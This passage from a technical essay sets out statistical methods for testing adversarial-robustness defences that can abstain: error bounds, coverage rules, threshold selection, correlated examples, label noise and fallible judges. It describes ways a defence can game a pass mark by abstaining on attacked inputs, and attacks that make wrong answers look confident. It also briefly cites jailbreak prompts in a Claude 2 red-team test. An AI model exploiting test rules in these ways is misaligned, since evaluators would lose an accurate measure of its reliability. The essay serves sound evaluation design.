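The pass mark of two errors in 6,300 counts only answered inputs. The organisers choose how many examples to prepare, but the number answered depends on the defence. At exactly 80% coverage, a defence needs 7,875 examples to give 6,300 answers on average. The number of answers varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 35, so such a defence would fall short about half the time on 7,875 examples, about 5% of the time on 7,950, and well under 1% of the time on 8,000. A set of 8,000 is therefore a sensible size for the running example.

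A defence that abstains much more often leaves far less evidence about its error rate, even if its score is the same. The defences in the table all make no errors on a set of 8,000 test examples, so they would all score 100% accuracy. The table shows the upper bound on the selective error rate for each.

| Inputs answered out of 8,000 | Coverage | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.037% |
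| 6,400 | 80% | 0.047% |
| 2,995 | 37% | 0.10% |
| 800 | 10% | 0.37% |
| 80 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 0.15% | 22% |

The organisers can allow a defence more errors if it answers more inputs. For a 0.1% ceiling, the limit is two errors for 6,294 to 7,751 answers and three for 7,752 to the full 8,000. This keeps the chance of a false pass at most 5%, however many inputs the defence answers.

The running example also includes the claim that the defence answers at least 80% of inputs, and a measured coverage of 80% does not establish this. A defence with a true coverage of 79.9% would answer at least 6,400 of 8,000 inputs about 42% of the time. To support the coverage claim with 95% confidence, the organisers must require about 6,460 answers, or 80.75%. They do not need to split the 5% chance of error between the two requirements, because a defence that violates either one would have to pass that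 requirement's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### Where to require coverage

Organisers can require coverage on the attacked images, require it only on clean images, or set no coverage requirement and count errors as a share of all inputs. The next table applies a 0.1% error limit under each rule to four invented defences, all of which label every clean photograph correctly. The percentages are true rates, so they have no sampling error.

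| Behaviour on attacked images | 80% coverage required under attack | 80% coverage required on clean images only | Errors as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on all of them | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Answers 1% and gets 5% of those wrong | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Answers 80% and gets 0.12% of those wrong | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Answers 80% and gets none wrong, but would mislabel the other 20% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

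The bird-or-bicycle warm-up measured accuracy at 80% coverage on the attacked images. Passing under this rule supports the claim that the defence still answers most inputs under these attacks and is rarely wrong when it does. The defence in the last row cannot classify a fifth of the images, but it is reasonable that it passes because it abstains on exactly those.

A defence can exploit a coverage requirement if the organisers pool several attacks. The boundary attack supplied only 100 of the warm-up's 2,100 attacked examples. If the organisers had required 80% coverage of the whole pool, a defence could have abstained on every boundary example and still had 95% coverage. If three attacks supplied equal shares of the pool, a defence could abstain on 60% of the images from one attack and still meet the 80% requirement. If the claim has to hold for each attack, the organisers need to apply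 the coverage requirement to each attack separately.

Ties can also cause problems when the organisers' program ranks inputs by confidence and drops the lowest fifth. The few-line defence that Brown and colleagues wrote against the warm-up's pixel attacks outputs only zeros and ones, so all its answers have the same confidence, and which ones count depends on the tie-breaking rule. The organisers should break ties at random, without using the labels.

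The contest the organisers proposed in 2018 would have required coverage only on clean images and let a defence abstain on every adversarial input. A pass would have supported the claim that the defence abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, but not that it is useful under attack, since an attacker might be able to make it abstain at will. A defence can exploit the rule most easily by abstaining whenever it detects signs of alteration or anything unfamiliar. That does not affect the scoring of a contest where one error breaks a defence, but it does affect a test that counts errors, because a defence that answers only 12 attacked images has an upper bound of 22% on its selective error rate, however many images the organisers prepared.

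Counting errors as a share of all inputs makes the statistics easier because every defence has the same number of trials, and 2,995 examples without a wrong answer are always enough to support a 0.1% limit. But a defence can pass by abstaining, as the table shows, and a pass is little guide to how far to trust an answer. Traub and colleagues recommend this measure for comparing methods across all possible thresholds, whereas a test with a pass mark uses only one threshold.

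Organisers who prefer a fixed number of trials can combine this measure with a coverage requirement. If a defence answers at least 80% of inputs and gives wrong answers on at most 0.08% of all inputs, its selective error rate is at most 0.1%. Supporting the 0.08% limit with two permitted errors takes about 7,870 examples, so this method doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. It is also stricter on defences that abstain less, because one that answers every input can have a selective error rate of at most 0.08%.

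The same issue arises with language models. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) let models abstain without penalty when judging scientific claims. A model that never answers would then be ideal, so they also report coverage and aim for the lowest selective error at a given coverage.

### When the binomial bound survives a threshold

The binomial bound holds if a team fixes its confidence threshold before the test. The answered inputs are then independent draws from the part of the population that the defence answers, so given $n$ answered inputs, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution.

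The bound also holds if the organisers rank the test inputs by confidence and keep the top 80%. The ranking does not use the labels, so the organisers cannot favour a threshold at which the defence happened to do well. Given the highest score among the dropped inputs, the kept inputs are independent draws from all inputs with higher scores, so the bound applies to a defence that uses this score as its threshold. The organisers should publish the score, because someone who receives images one at a time has no batch to rank.

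Teams can do the same on their own data before they submit. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which for 80% coverage sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of the confidence scores on held-out data. This needs no labels, though the coverage on new inputs will differ a little from the target.

The bound fails if someone picks the threshold after seeing the errors. Suppose a defence's confidence scores carry no information, so that its selective error rate is just above 0.1% at every threshold. On 8,000 examples, a team has at most a 5% chance of a false pass if it fixes the threshold in advance, but about an 11% chance if it tries every threshold and reports any that passes. Requiring the threshold to leave at least 6,400 answers lowers that 11% to about 6.5%, because there are fewer thresholds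 to try. The increase is modest because neighbouring thresholds share most of their answered inputs. It could be larger if the team also chose among several confidence scores or set a separate threshold for each attack.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search for a threshold

A team may still want to use the errors, since they show how far it can lower the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that does this and pays for it with a stricter bound. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled examples, a target error rate $r^*$ and a permitted chance of failure $\delta$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. It then works as follows:

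1. Sort the examples from least to most confident, and start with the whole list as the search range.
2. Take the example in the middle of the range and use its confidence as the threshold.
3. Count the examples at or above the threshold, which are the answered inputs, and the errors among them.
4. Compute the exact binomial upper bound from these two counts, with $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$, where $k$ is $\log_2 m$ rounded up.
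5. If the bound is below $r^*$, continue with the less confident half of the range, so that the next threshold is lower and coverage rises. Otherwise, continue with the more confident half.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been $k$ rounds, then return the last threshold and its bound.

Each round halves the range, so about $\log_2 m$ rounds narrow it to a single example, or 13 rounds for 8,000 examples. If each of the 13 bounds has at most a 0.05/13 chance of being too low, the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%. This follows from adding up the 13 chances (the union bound), which works even though the results are related.

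Dividing the 5% raises the number of answered inputs needed to support a 0.1% ceiling from 2,995 to 5,558 if the model makes no errors, and from 6,294 to about 9,600 if it makes two. At 80% coverage, getting about 9,600 answers requires roughly 12,000 examples.

The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, even if that threshold missed the target, so users have to check the returned bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the bound can be far from the target if the confidence scores rank the inputs badly.

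Their proof sketch has a gap. It applies the binomial bound to each threshold as if it were fixed in advance, but after the first round the search picks each threshold based on earlier errors. Covering every threshold the search could reach might mean dividing the 5% by as many as 8,000. A perfect score would then need almost 12,000 answers, more than the set contains. Fixing a list of 13 thresholds before looking at the errors closes the gap without making the bound stricter than the algorithm's.

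In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network was 93.54% accurate when it answered every input. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with a $\delta$ of 0.001. For a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.56% of the second set and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

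The threshold worked well on new photographs, but the numbers do not seem to support the stated guarantee. On the first set, the network answered 78.22% of the images and got 0.79% of those wrong, or about 31 of 3,911. Geifman and El-Yaniv report an upper bound of 0.99%, but the exact bound for those counts is 1.07% at 95% confidence and about 1.5% at the much higher confidence their formula requires. The target error rate was also ten times the running example's ceiling.

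### Testing a list of thresholds

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The user lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target $\alpha$. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors among the answered inputs if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$. For a selective classifier, this chance comes from the binomial distribution, so a p-value of 0.05 or less is equivalent to an exact 95% upper bound at or below $\alpha$. To limit the chance of accepting any threshold whose error rate is above $\alpha$, the user can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds on the list, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv divide it by the number of rounds.

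Another method, fixed sequence testing, avoids dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. The user orders the thresholds before seeing the errors, usually from strictest to loosest. The procedure tests each one in turn at the full $\delta$ and stops at the first that fails. To accept any bad threshold, it would first have to accept the earliest bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. The user can then pick any accepted threshold, including the one with the highest coverage.

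| How the team chooses the threshold | Answers needed for a perfect score, 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 2,995 |
| Fixed list of 13, Bonferroni correction | 5,558 |
| Fixed list of 1,001, Bonferroni correction | 9,900 |
| Fixed order, stopping at the first failure | 2,995 |

Fixed sequence testing needs a starting threshold that leaves enough answers. If the strictest threshold leaves fewer than 2,995, it cannot pass the test for a 0.1% error ceiling even with no errors, and the procedure stops at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when testing the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 5,000 images to choose among 1,001 thresholds and excluded any with fewer than 25 answers. A minimum of 25 was enough because their target error rate was 15%.

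Starting at 2,995 answers is also risky, because a single error ends the search. A defence with a selective error rate of 0.01% at that threshold would fail the first step 26% of the time. Starting at 6,400 answers, where the procedure allows two errors, reduces this to about 3%.

*Learn then Test* applies to much more than abstention, including cases where the error rate both rises and falls as the threshold increases, where a model has several settings to choose, and where the model must meet several targets at once. With several targets, it uses the largest of the p-values. By the same reasoning, benchmark organisers can test the error ceiling and the minimum coverage each at the 5% level.

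Teams can use these methods on their own labelled data before they submit. The official test then checks only one threshold, so it can use the ordinary bound.

### A guarantee on average

A related method, conformal risk control, chooses a threshold so that the average loss on a new input stays below a target. It requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, but the selective error rate, which is the share of errors among the remaining answers, can rise when a stricter threshold removes many correct answers and few wrong ones.

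*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends conformal risk control to losses that can rise or fall as the threshold increases. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and an abstention has a loss of $\alpha$, the target error rate. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective error rate is at most $\alpha$. Raising the threshold replaces answers with abstentions, which lowers the loss for wrong answers and raises it for correct ones.

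The new guarantee depends on stability, meaning how much the loss changes when the method chooses its threshold with one example removed. If removing an example raises the average loss by at most $\beta$, the user can aim for $\alpha-\beta$ and keep the average loss on new inputs at or below $\alpha$. For selective classification, Angelopoulos proves that

$$\beta\le\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

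Here $n$ is the number of labelled examples, and $K$ is the furthest the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when the method leaves out one example. If the confidence scores rank the inputs well, the threshold moves little and $\beta$ is small.

Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled examples and a target accuracy of 90% on answered inputs. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.006. The correction raised average accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above. *Learn then Test*, run at 90% confidence, set much stricter thresholds, so the model answered fewer inputs.

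*Learn then Test* and Angelopoulos's method give different guarantees, so this comparison doesn't show that *Learn then Test* is wasteful. Angelopoulos's method controls the error rate averaged over repeated choices of the labelled examples, so the rate may be above the target for many individual choices. For a certificate, that could mean a large share of certified defences are above the ceiling. The method suits someone who calibrates many systems and cares about the total number of errors.

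It is also hard to use when the target is very low. A $\beta$ of 0.006 is 0.6 percentage points, six times the running example's ceiling, so subtracting it would leave a negative target. $\beta$ would differ for another model and a larger set. Angelopoulos estimates $\beta$ by the bootstrap, but there is still no proof that this estimate is reliable.

### Attacks on the confidence scores

All these guarantees assume that the labelled examples and the later inputs come from the same population. Attackers can break this assumption by changing the inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv made tiny changes to images that left a network's accuracy intact but made it more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The attack worked on ordinary confidence scores, on two methods that average several predictions, and on SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and to abstain at the same time.

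Suppose a model mislabels 5% of images, whether clean or attacked. At 80% coverage, it answers only the 80% of images on which it is most confident. On clean images, its errors all have low confidence, so it makes none on the images it answers. If an attack makes the errors its most confident predictions, it answers all the images it mislabels. Its selective error rate is then 5/80, or 6.25%, although its accuracy over all images is still 95%.

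Choosing the threshold on attacked images solves this problem for the attacks used to make those images. If the attack is a fixed procedure applied to randomly drawn photographs, each photograph is still an independent trial, and the binomial bound holds for that procedure. The bound does not cover an attacker who changes the procedure in response to the threshold.

To test the defence as people would use it, the organisers also have to set the confidence threshold before running the attack, and make the attack search for wrong answers with confidence above it. If they instead run an attack that stops as soon as the label is wrong, and apply the threshold afterwards, many of the wrong labels may have low confidence and drop out of the count. The result then measures robustness against an attacker who does not know that the defence can abstain.

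### Scoring abstentions under attack

Researchers who study robustness with abstention often score each photograph by the worst result an attacker can achieve within a distance limit $\epsilon$. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a photograph as an error if the defence mislabels or abstains on the clean version, or if it mislabels any altered version within the limit. Abstaining on an altered version does not count as an error. This rule resembles the proposed contest's but is stricter on clean photographs, because a defence that abstains on 20% of them has an error rate of at least 20%.

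Tramèr proved that unpenalised abstention helps less than it seems to. Any defence with a given error rate at distance $\epsilon$ under this score can be turned into a classifier that never abstains and whose error rate at distance $\epsilon/2$ is no higher. The new classifier copies the defence's answer for an image if there is one, and otherwise searches within $\epsilon/2$ of that image for one the defence does answer and copies that answer.

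This works for any photograph that the original defence handles correctly. The clean photograph is within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one, and the defence answers it, so the search always finds an image that the defence answers. That image is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the clean photograph, and the defence never gives a wrong answer within that distance. The search would take far too long in practice, but the new classifier needs no more training data than the original defence.

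Organisers can use the theorem to judge whether a result is plausible. Tramèr gives the example of a CIFAR-10 defence that can abstain, with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. That claim implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known result without extra training data was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 such published defences and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Later attacks completely broke many of these defences.

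The check does not disprove a defence's claim, because slow computation might make better classifiers possible. Tramèr answers that the evidence so far points to a shortage of training data as the main obstacle. So when a defence that abstains freely gets a surprisingly high score, weak attacks are a more likely explanation than a breakthrough.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that letting a model abstain without penalty hides a practical problem. If a self-driving car's classifier abstains on a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. They examined CCAT, a defence for handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It abstained on only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.50% robust accuracy under Tramèr's score. But changes of 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the limit, could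 make it abstain on 99.30% of the test images.

Chen and colleagues therefore make the cost of an abstention depend on the size $r$ of the change. One version charges the full cost of an error for abstentions up to a chosen fraction of the limit and nothing beyond it. Another lowers the cost gradually:

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t$$

With $t=1$, an abstention counts as a full error on a clean image, half an error on an image perturbed halfway to the limit, and no error at the limit. Since applications differ in how heavily they should penalize abstentions, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of the error rate when abstentions count as errors up to a fraction $a$ of the limit, for every $a$ from 0 to 1. At $a=0$ this is Tramèr's score, and at $a=1$ every abstention counts as an error.

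For tasks with two classes, such as telling birds from bicycles, their analysis also shows how much abstention can help at each point on the curve. Start with a classifier that never abstains, and make it abstain near the boundary between its two classes. With the best width for that zone, the new defence's error rate at the full limit $\epsilon$ is no higher than the original's at a distance of

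$$\frac{1+a}{2}\,\epsilon$$

If abstentions on altered images never count as errors, the original classifier only has to be robust to changes up to half the limit, which agrees with Tramèr's factor of two. If abstentions on changes up to a quarter of the limit count as errors, it has to be robust to changes up to 62.5% of the limit.

A benchmark with a 0.1% error ceiling cannot count these abstentions as errors, because a defence would then fail for abstaining on a few slightly altered photographs in every thousand. The organisers can instead require higher coverage on slightly altered photographs, such as 95% for changes up to a quarter of the limit, and keep 80% for the rest. A defence like CCAT would probably fail the 95% requirement if the attack also searched for small changes that make the defence abstain.

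## Related examples and wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that every answered input is a separate trial with a correct label. Few test sets meet both conditions, because altering one photograph ten times is much easier than finding ten photographs, and people who label thousands of images make mistakes.

### Why ten altered copies are not ten trials

Suppose the organisers alter 100 photographs in ten ways each, and a defence classifies all 1,000 images correctly. If the results were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 0.30%. But all ten copies of a photograph share whatever makes it hard to classify, such as a bird the same colour as the leaves behind it. In the extreme case, a defence gets all ten copies right or all ten wrong. Nine of the ten copies then add no evidence, so the test has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 2.95%.

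Most tests fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation $r$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. When errors are rare, $r$ is roughly the chance that a second copy of a photograph fools the defence, given that the first copy did. If $r$ is 0.1 and the error rate is 0.1%, another copy of a photograph that has already fooled the defence is about 100 times as likely to fool it as a random image is.

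The result for one image has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the error rate. In a group of $m$ images, each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs adds a covariance of $r\,p(1-p)$, so the number of errors in the group has variance

$$m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of examples by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would measure the error rate just as precisely.

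With ten copies per photograph and $r=0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so the running example needs about 15,000 images instead of 7,875. The organisers could make these from 1,500 photographs. With two copies per photograph, the design effect is only 1.1, so they would need fewer images, about 8,660, but more photographs, about 4,330.

Each extra copy of the same photographs adds less to the effective sample size, which stays below the number of photographs divided by $r$ however many copies the organisers make. With $r=0.1$, the effective sample size for 100 photographs is always below 1,000.

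Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its correlation was 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the model, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

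### From a planning figure to a final bound

The design effect is useful for planning because it requires only a group size and a guess at $r$. However, it describes the variance of the error rate, while a pass depends on the chance of seeing very few errors, which can differ between two tests with the same variance.

The formula is approximate even for ordinary estimates. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, in groups of 8 to 135. The formula gave an effective sample size of 812, but repeatedly resampling whole questions and measuring how much the results varied gave about 1,300.

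A beta-binomial model suits the final analysis better. It gives each photograph its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats the copies of that photograph as independent trials at that rate. With $T$ photographs and $m$ copies of each, the chance of no errors is

$$\left[\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{p\,s}{s+i}\right)\right]^{T},\qquad s=\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound after a perfect score. The table shows this bound for the 1,000 images made from 100 photographs.

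| Treatment of the ten copies | 95% upper bound after no errors |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.30% |
| Beta-binomial, $r=0.1$ | 0.43% |
| Design effect, $r=0.1$ | 0.57% |
| Beta-binomial, $r=0.5$ | 1.0% |
| Each photograph counts once | 2.95% |

At $r=0.1$ the design effect is too cautious, because it accounts for photographs that cause several errors each, while a single error is enough to rule out a perfect score. It is also too cautious in the running example, where multiplying 6,300 answered inputs by 1.9 gives 11,970. If the organisers still permit only two errors, a defence at the 0.1% ceiling passes about 0.6% of the time. Under the beta-binomial model with $r=0.1$, they could permit four errors and still keep the chance of a false pass below 5%.

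Bowyer and colleagues tested several intervals on simulated benchmarks with grouped questions. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial interval captured the true accuracy as often as it should at every test size. The number of groups also matters. Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% average accuracy on about 30 texts from each of 20 people. With a correlation near 0.1, an Agresti-Coull interval based on the effective sample size captured the true accuracy 93.0% of the time. A further correction for having only 20 people raised this to 94.7%.

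Statisticians disagree about whether to use the effective sample size in the exact binomial bound. The US National Center for Health Statistics does so for complex surveys (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*). Kaur advises against it because the exact bound is defined for a whole number of independent trials. She recommends reporting the ordinary exact bound beside one from a model of the grouping. If the benchmark has a pass mark, the bound from the model should be used to judge whether it is met.

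### A perfect score cannot reveal the correlation

An analyst estimates $r$ by comparing how much results vary between photographs with how much they vary within each photograph. After a perfect score, neither varies, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. A nearly perfect defence could get all 1,000 answers right whether its rare errors were scattered or concentrated in a few photographs.

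Health surveys have the same problem when nobody in a sample has a condition. Parker and colleagues note that the estimated variance is then zero and the effective sample size is undefined. The agency uses the actual sample size instead and flags the estimate for a statistician to review. For a benchmark, using the actual size would give the most favourable bound in the table, 0.30%, so it is a poor default when a pass depends on that choice.

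A Bayesian model still gives an upper bound after a perfect score, but its assumptions about $r$ then come entirely from the prior. With the priors that Bowyer and colleagues used, which favour strong correlation, the 1,000 correct answers give an upper bound of about 1.8%. That is four times the bound for $r=0.1$, and we can't tell from the test results which bound is closer to the truth.

Organisers can estimate $r$ from other defences' errors on the same images, although a new defence may fail in a different pattern. They can avoid estimating $r$ by counting each photograph as one trial, which fails if any copy of the photograph causes an error. The average error rate per image can't be higher than the share of photographs that fail, so an upper bound on that share also bounds the error rate, whatever the correlation among copies. The running example then needs about 6,300 answered photographs,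 of which at most two may fail. Adding copies of each photograph makes the test harder to pass but doesn't increase the number of trials.

The original photographs may also be related to each other. Ten pictures of the same bird from one afternoon belong in one group, even if the organisers alter each picture only once.

### Four flagged prompts out of 328

In Anthropic's test of Claude 2, the responses were grouped by prompt, with five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts were flagged, and Kaur calculates an exact two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that would be flagged.

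If each flagged prompt produced exactly one bad response and the five responses to a prompt were independent, the four cases could be counted as four bad responses out of 1,640. That would lower the upper limit to 0.62%, about a fifth of the limit for prompts. But Kaur writes that, according to Anthropic's model card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which would be two or three of the five.

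That detail narrows the possibilities a little. If the prompt produced two bad responses and the other three flagged prompts produced one each, there were five bad responses in total, or 0.3%, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is about 0.1. If it produced three and the others produced five each, there were 18, or 1.1%, and the correlation is about 0.9. The 1,640 responses therefore give as much information as about 350 to 1,200 independent ones. Anthropic could have settled this by publishing the number of bad responses for each prompt.

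The prompts may also be related to each other. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that the prompts included common jailbreaks from the internet. If several prompts used the same jailbreak, even the interval for prompts is too narrow. The article also repeated the count of four in 328 without mentioning that there were five responses per prompt, so its readers could not tell that the number of responses differed from the number of prompts.

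### How wrong labels fail a perfect model

Labelling mistakes can matter more than grouping when the pass mark is close to 100%. If 0.2% of labels are wrong, a model that never errs gets a perfect score on 1,000 examples only if all the labels are right, which has probability $0.998^{1000}$, or 13.5%. On 2,995 examples, the probability is 0.25%.

Allowing two errors doesn't help much. Among 6,300 answered inputs, a 0.2% label error rate gives about 13 wrong labels on average, and a perfect defence would pass about once in 3,200 tests. For it to pass 95% of the time, the label error rate must be below about 0.013%, which is less than one wrong label in the set on average. Label errors also add to a defence's own errors. If both rates are 0.01%, the measured error rate is about 0.02%, and the defence's chance of passing falls from 97% to 87%.

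Wrong labels can also come in groups. If the organisers reuse the original photograph's label for every altered copy, one mislabelled photograph with ten copies can produce ten apparent errors and cause a perfect defence to fail the benchmark.

### Judges that miss failures

In tests of language models, a person or another model usually has to judge whether a response is a failure. If the judge flags correct responses by mistake, people can recheck the flagged ones. Missed failures are more dangerous because they count as correct and nobody rechecks them.

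If a judge catches 80% of failures, a true error rate of $p$ produces flagged failures at a rate of only $0.8p$. The upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score therefore rises by a quarter, from about $3/n$ to $3.75/n$. Supporting a 0.1% ceiling then takes 3,744 answered inputs instead of 2,995.

The organisers also need evidence for the 80%. Suppose they test the judge on 100 known failures and it catches 80. The exact method gives a lower limit of 70.8% on its catch rate at 97.5% confidence. If they also use 97.5% confidence for the error rate, the chance that either limit is wrong is at most 5%, and they need about 5,200 answers with a perfect score. This assumes that the known failures are as easy to spot as the ones in the test.

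A judge can agree with people at a high rate and still miss every failure. If only 0.1% of responses are failures, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 99.9% of the time. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw scores from language-model judges, even those that agree closely with people, and recommends correcting the scores with a subset that people have labelled. When failures are this rare, a random subset is inefficient because 1,000 responses would contain only one failure on average, so it is better to use known failures to measure what share the judge catches.

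Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little information, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times under each of three prompts, and compared the 52,500 verdicts with human labels. On the 150 answers from a set with equal numbers of right and wrong ones, the correlation between verdicts on the same answer was 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

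Taking a majority vote can't correct a judge that is usually wrong about failures. With one of the prompts, the smallest model approved 79% of the wrong answers. Zhang and Martinez also tried to estimate the judges' error rates from the verdicts alone. When they used a method that assumed independent verdicts, the 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly approved answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. The intervals from a beta-binomial version contained that value in 90% of cases on the balanced set. Larger judges may miss fewer failures, but organisers still have to measure how many they miss.

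### Relabelling fifteen benchmarks

When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, people often assume that the remaining errors come from bad labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this on 15 benchmarks that many considered solved, covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images. They wanted to produce "platinum" versions on which a reliable model could score 100%.

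They gave 3,662 questions to several leading language models. For 14 of the benchmarks, they inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete questions. For the visual benchmark, VQA v2.0, they relabelled every question they included.

They removed 662 questions (18%), 352 of them from VQA v2.0. In the other 14 benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions, about 10%, and corrected only 26 answers, so unclear questions were a much bigger problem than wrong answer keys. They removed 26 of the 300 questions sampled from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, but only nine of 600 from three sets of logic puzzles, probably because a program had generated the puzzles.

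Bad questions accounted for much, but not all, of the measured error. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K it fell from 10.1 to 5.2, and on a test of what pronouns refer to, only from 16.6 to 15.0. The best of the 24 models, OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting, still made 13 errors on the 2,752 remaining text questions. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that people can mistake real failures for label noise.

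The cleaned sets are too small to show that a model's error rate is very low. o1 made no errors on ten of the 15 sets, but even its perfect score on SVAMP's 273 remaining questions gives an upper bound of 1.1% on its error rate. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that sets this small can't reliably distinguish a model that makes no errors from one that errs 1% of the time.

### Unanimous labels and the examples they remove

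Another way to keep wrong labels out is to require all judges to agree, as the bird-or-bicycle contest planned to do. The last column gives a perfect defence's chance of making at most two apparent errors on 6,300 answered inputs, assuming each judge independently mislabels 1% of images.

| Labelling rule | Images removed | Wrong labels among those kept | Perfect defence passes |
|---|---|---|---|
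| One judge | None | 1% | Almost never |
| Majority of three | None | 0.03% | 71% |
| Unanimous three | 3% | 0.0001% | Almost always |

To keep 8,000 images under the unanimous rule, the organisers would start with about 8,250 and pay for almost 25,000 judgements, compared with 24,000 under the majority rule. The unanimous rule therefore adds little cost if most images are clear, but the cost rises when judges often disagree and the organisers have to find replacements.

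The tiny error rate in the last row holds only if the judges make mistakes independently. An image that misleads one judge will often mislead the others, especially if an attacker designed it to confuse people. If one image in 1,000 fools all three judges, unanimous labels are wrong about 0.1% of the time, and a perfect defence has only about a 5% chance of passing. The organisers can check for shared mistakes by having more careful judges relabel a random sample of the images.

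Removing disputed images also changes what the error rate measures. Suppose judges disagree on 5% of images, and a defence errs on 2% of those and on 0.05% of the rest. Its error rate is 0.05% without the disputed images, which is half the running example's ceiling of 0.1%, but about 0.15% on the full set, which is above the ceiling. In VQA v2.0, Vendrow and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions, chose images in pairs and rejected both if either was ambiguous. This left 248 of 600 questions, and a good score on them shows little about how a model handles unclear pictures.

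A claim about clear images is still worth testing if the organisers publish the share of images they removed and the rule they used. They can also keep the disputed images as a separate set and report how often the defence abstains on them, since abstaining is sensible when people disagree about an image.

### Why rechecking only the failures is unfair

If testers recheck only the examples that the model got wrong, they correct the labelling errors that lowered its score but miss those that raised it.

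Suppose a two-class test has 6,300 answered inputs, and about 12 of them (0.2%) have wrong labels. These images are hard, so the model gets half of them wrong too. The scoring program records its six right answers as errors and its six wrong answers as successes, because the wrong answers match the labels. Rechecking the recorded errors corrects the first six but misses the other six, which were recorded as successes. The model then appears to have made no errors, although its true error rate is about 0.1%, equal to the running example's ceiling.

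Reviewers who know that the model failed on an image may also be quicker to call it ambiguous than if the model had agreed with the label. If each team disputes only its own defence's failures, the defences are scored on different test sets and their scores are no longer comparable.

Vendrow and colleagues reduced this bias by inspecting every question that any of several models failed. They point out that the method still misses questions on which every model agrees with a wrong or arbitrary answer, so their counts of bad questions are minimums. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* uses statistical patterns in many models' answers to flag suspicious questions for experts. Organisers can use either method before they accept submissions, so that no submitted defence influences which labels they check.

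If doubts arise after the test, reviewers should recheck failures and successes together without knowing which is which. Rechecking a small sample of successes is not enough to show that hidden errors are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that they affect at most 0.05% of the successes, reviewers would have to recheck about 6,000 and find no errors. With 6,300 answered inputs, the organisers might as well relabel the whole set.

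## Many submissions, reused test sets and stopping early

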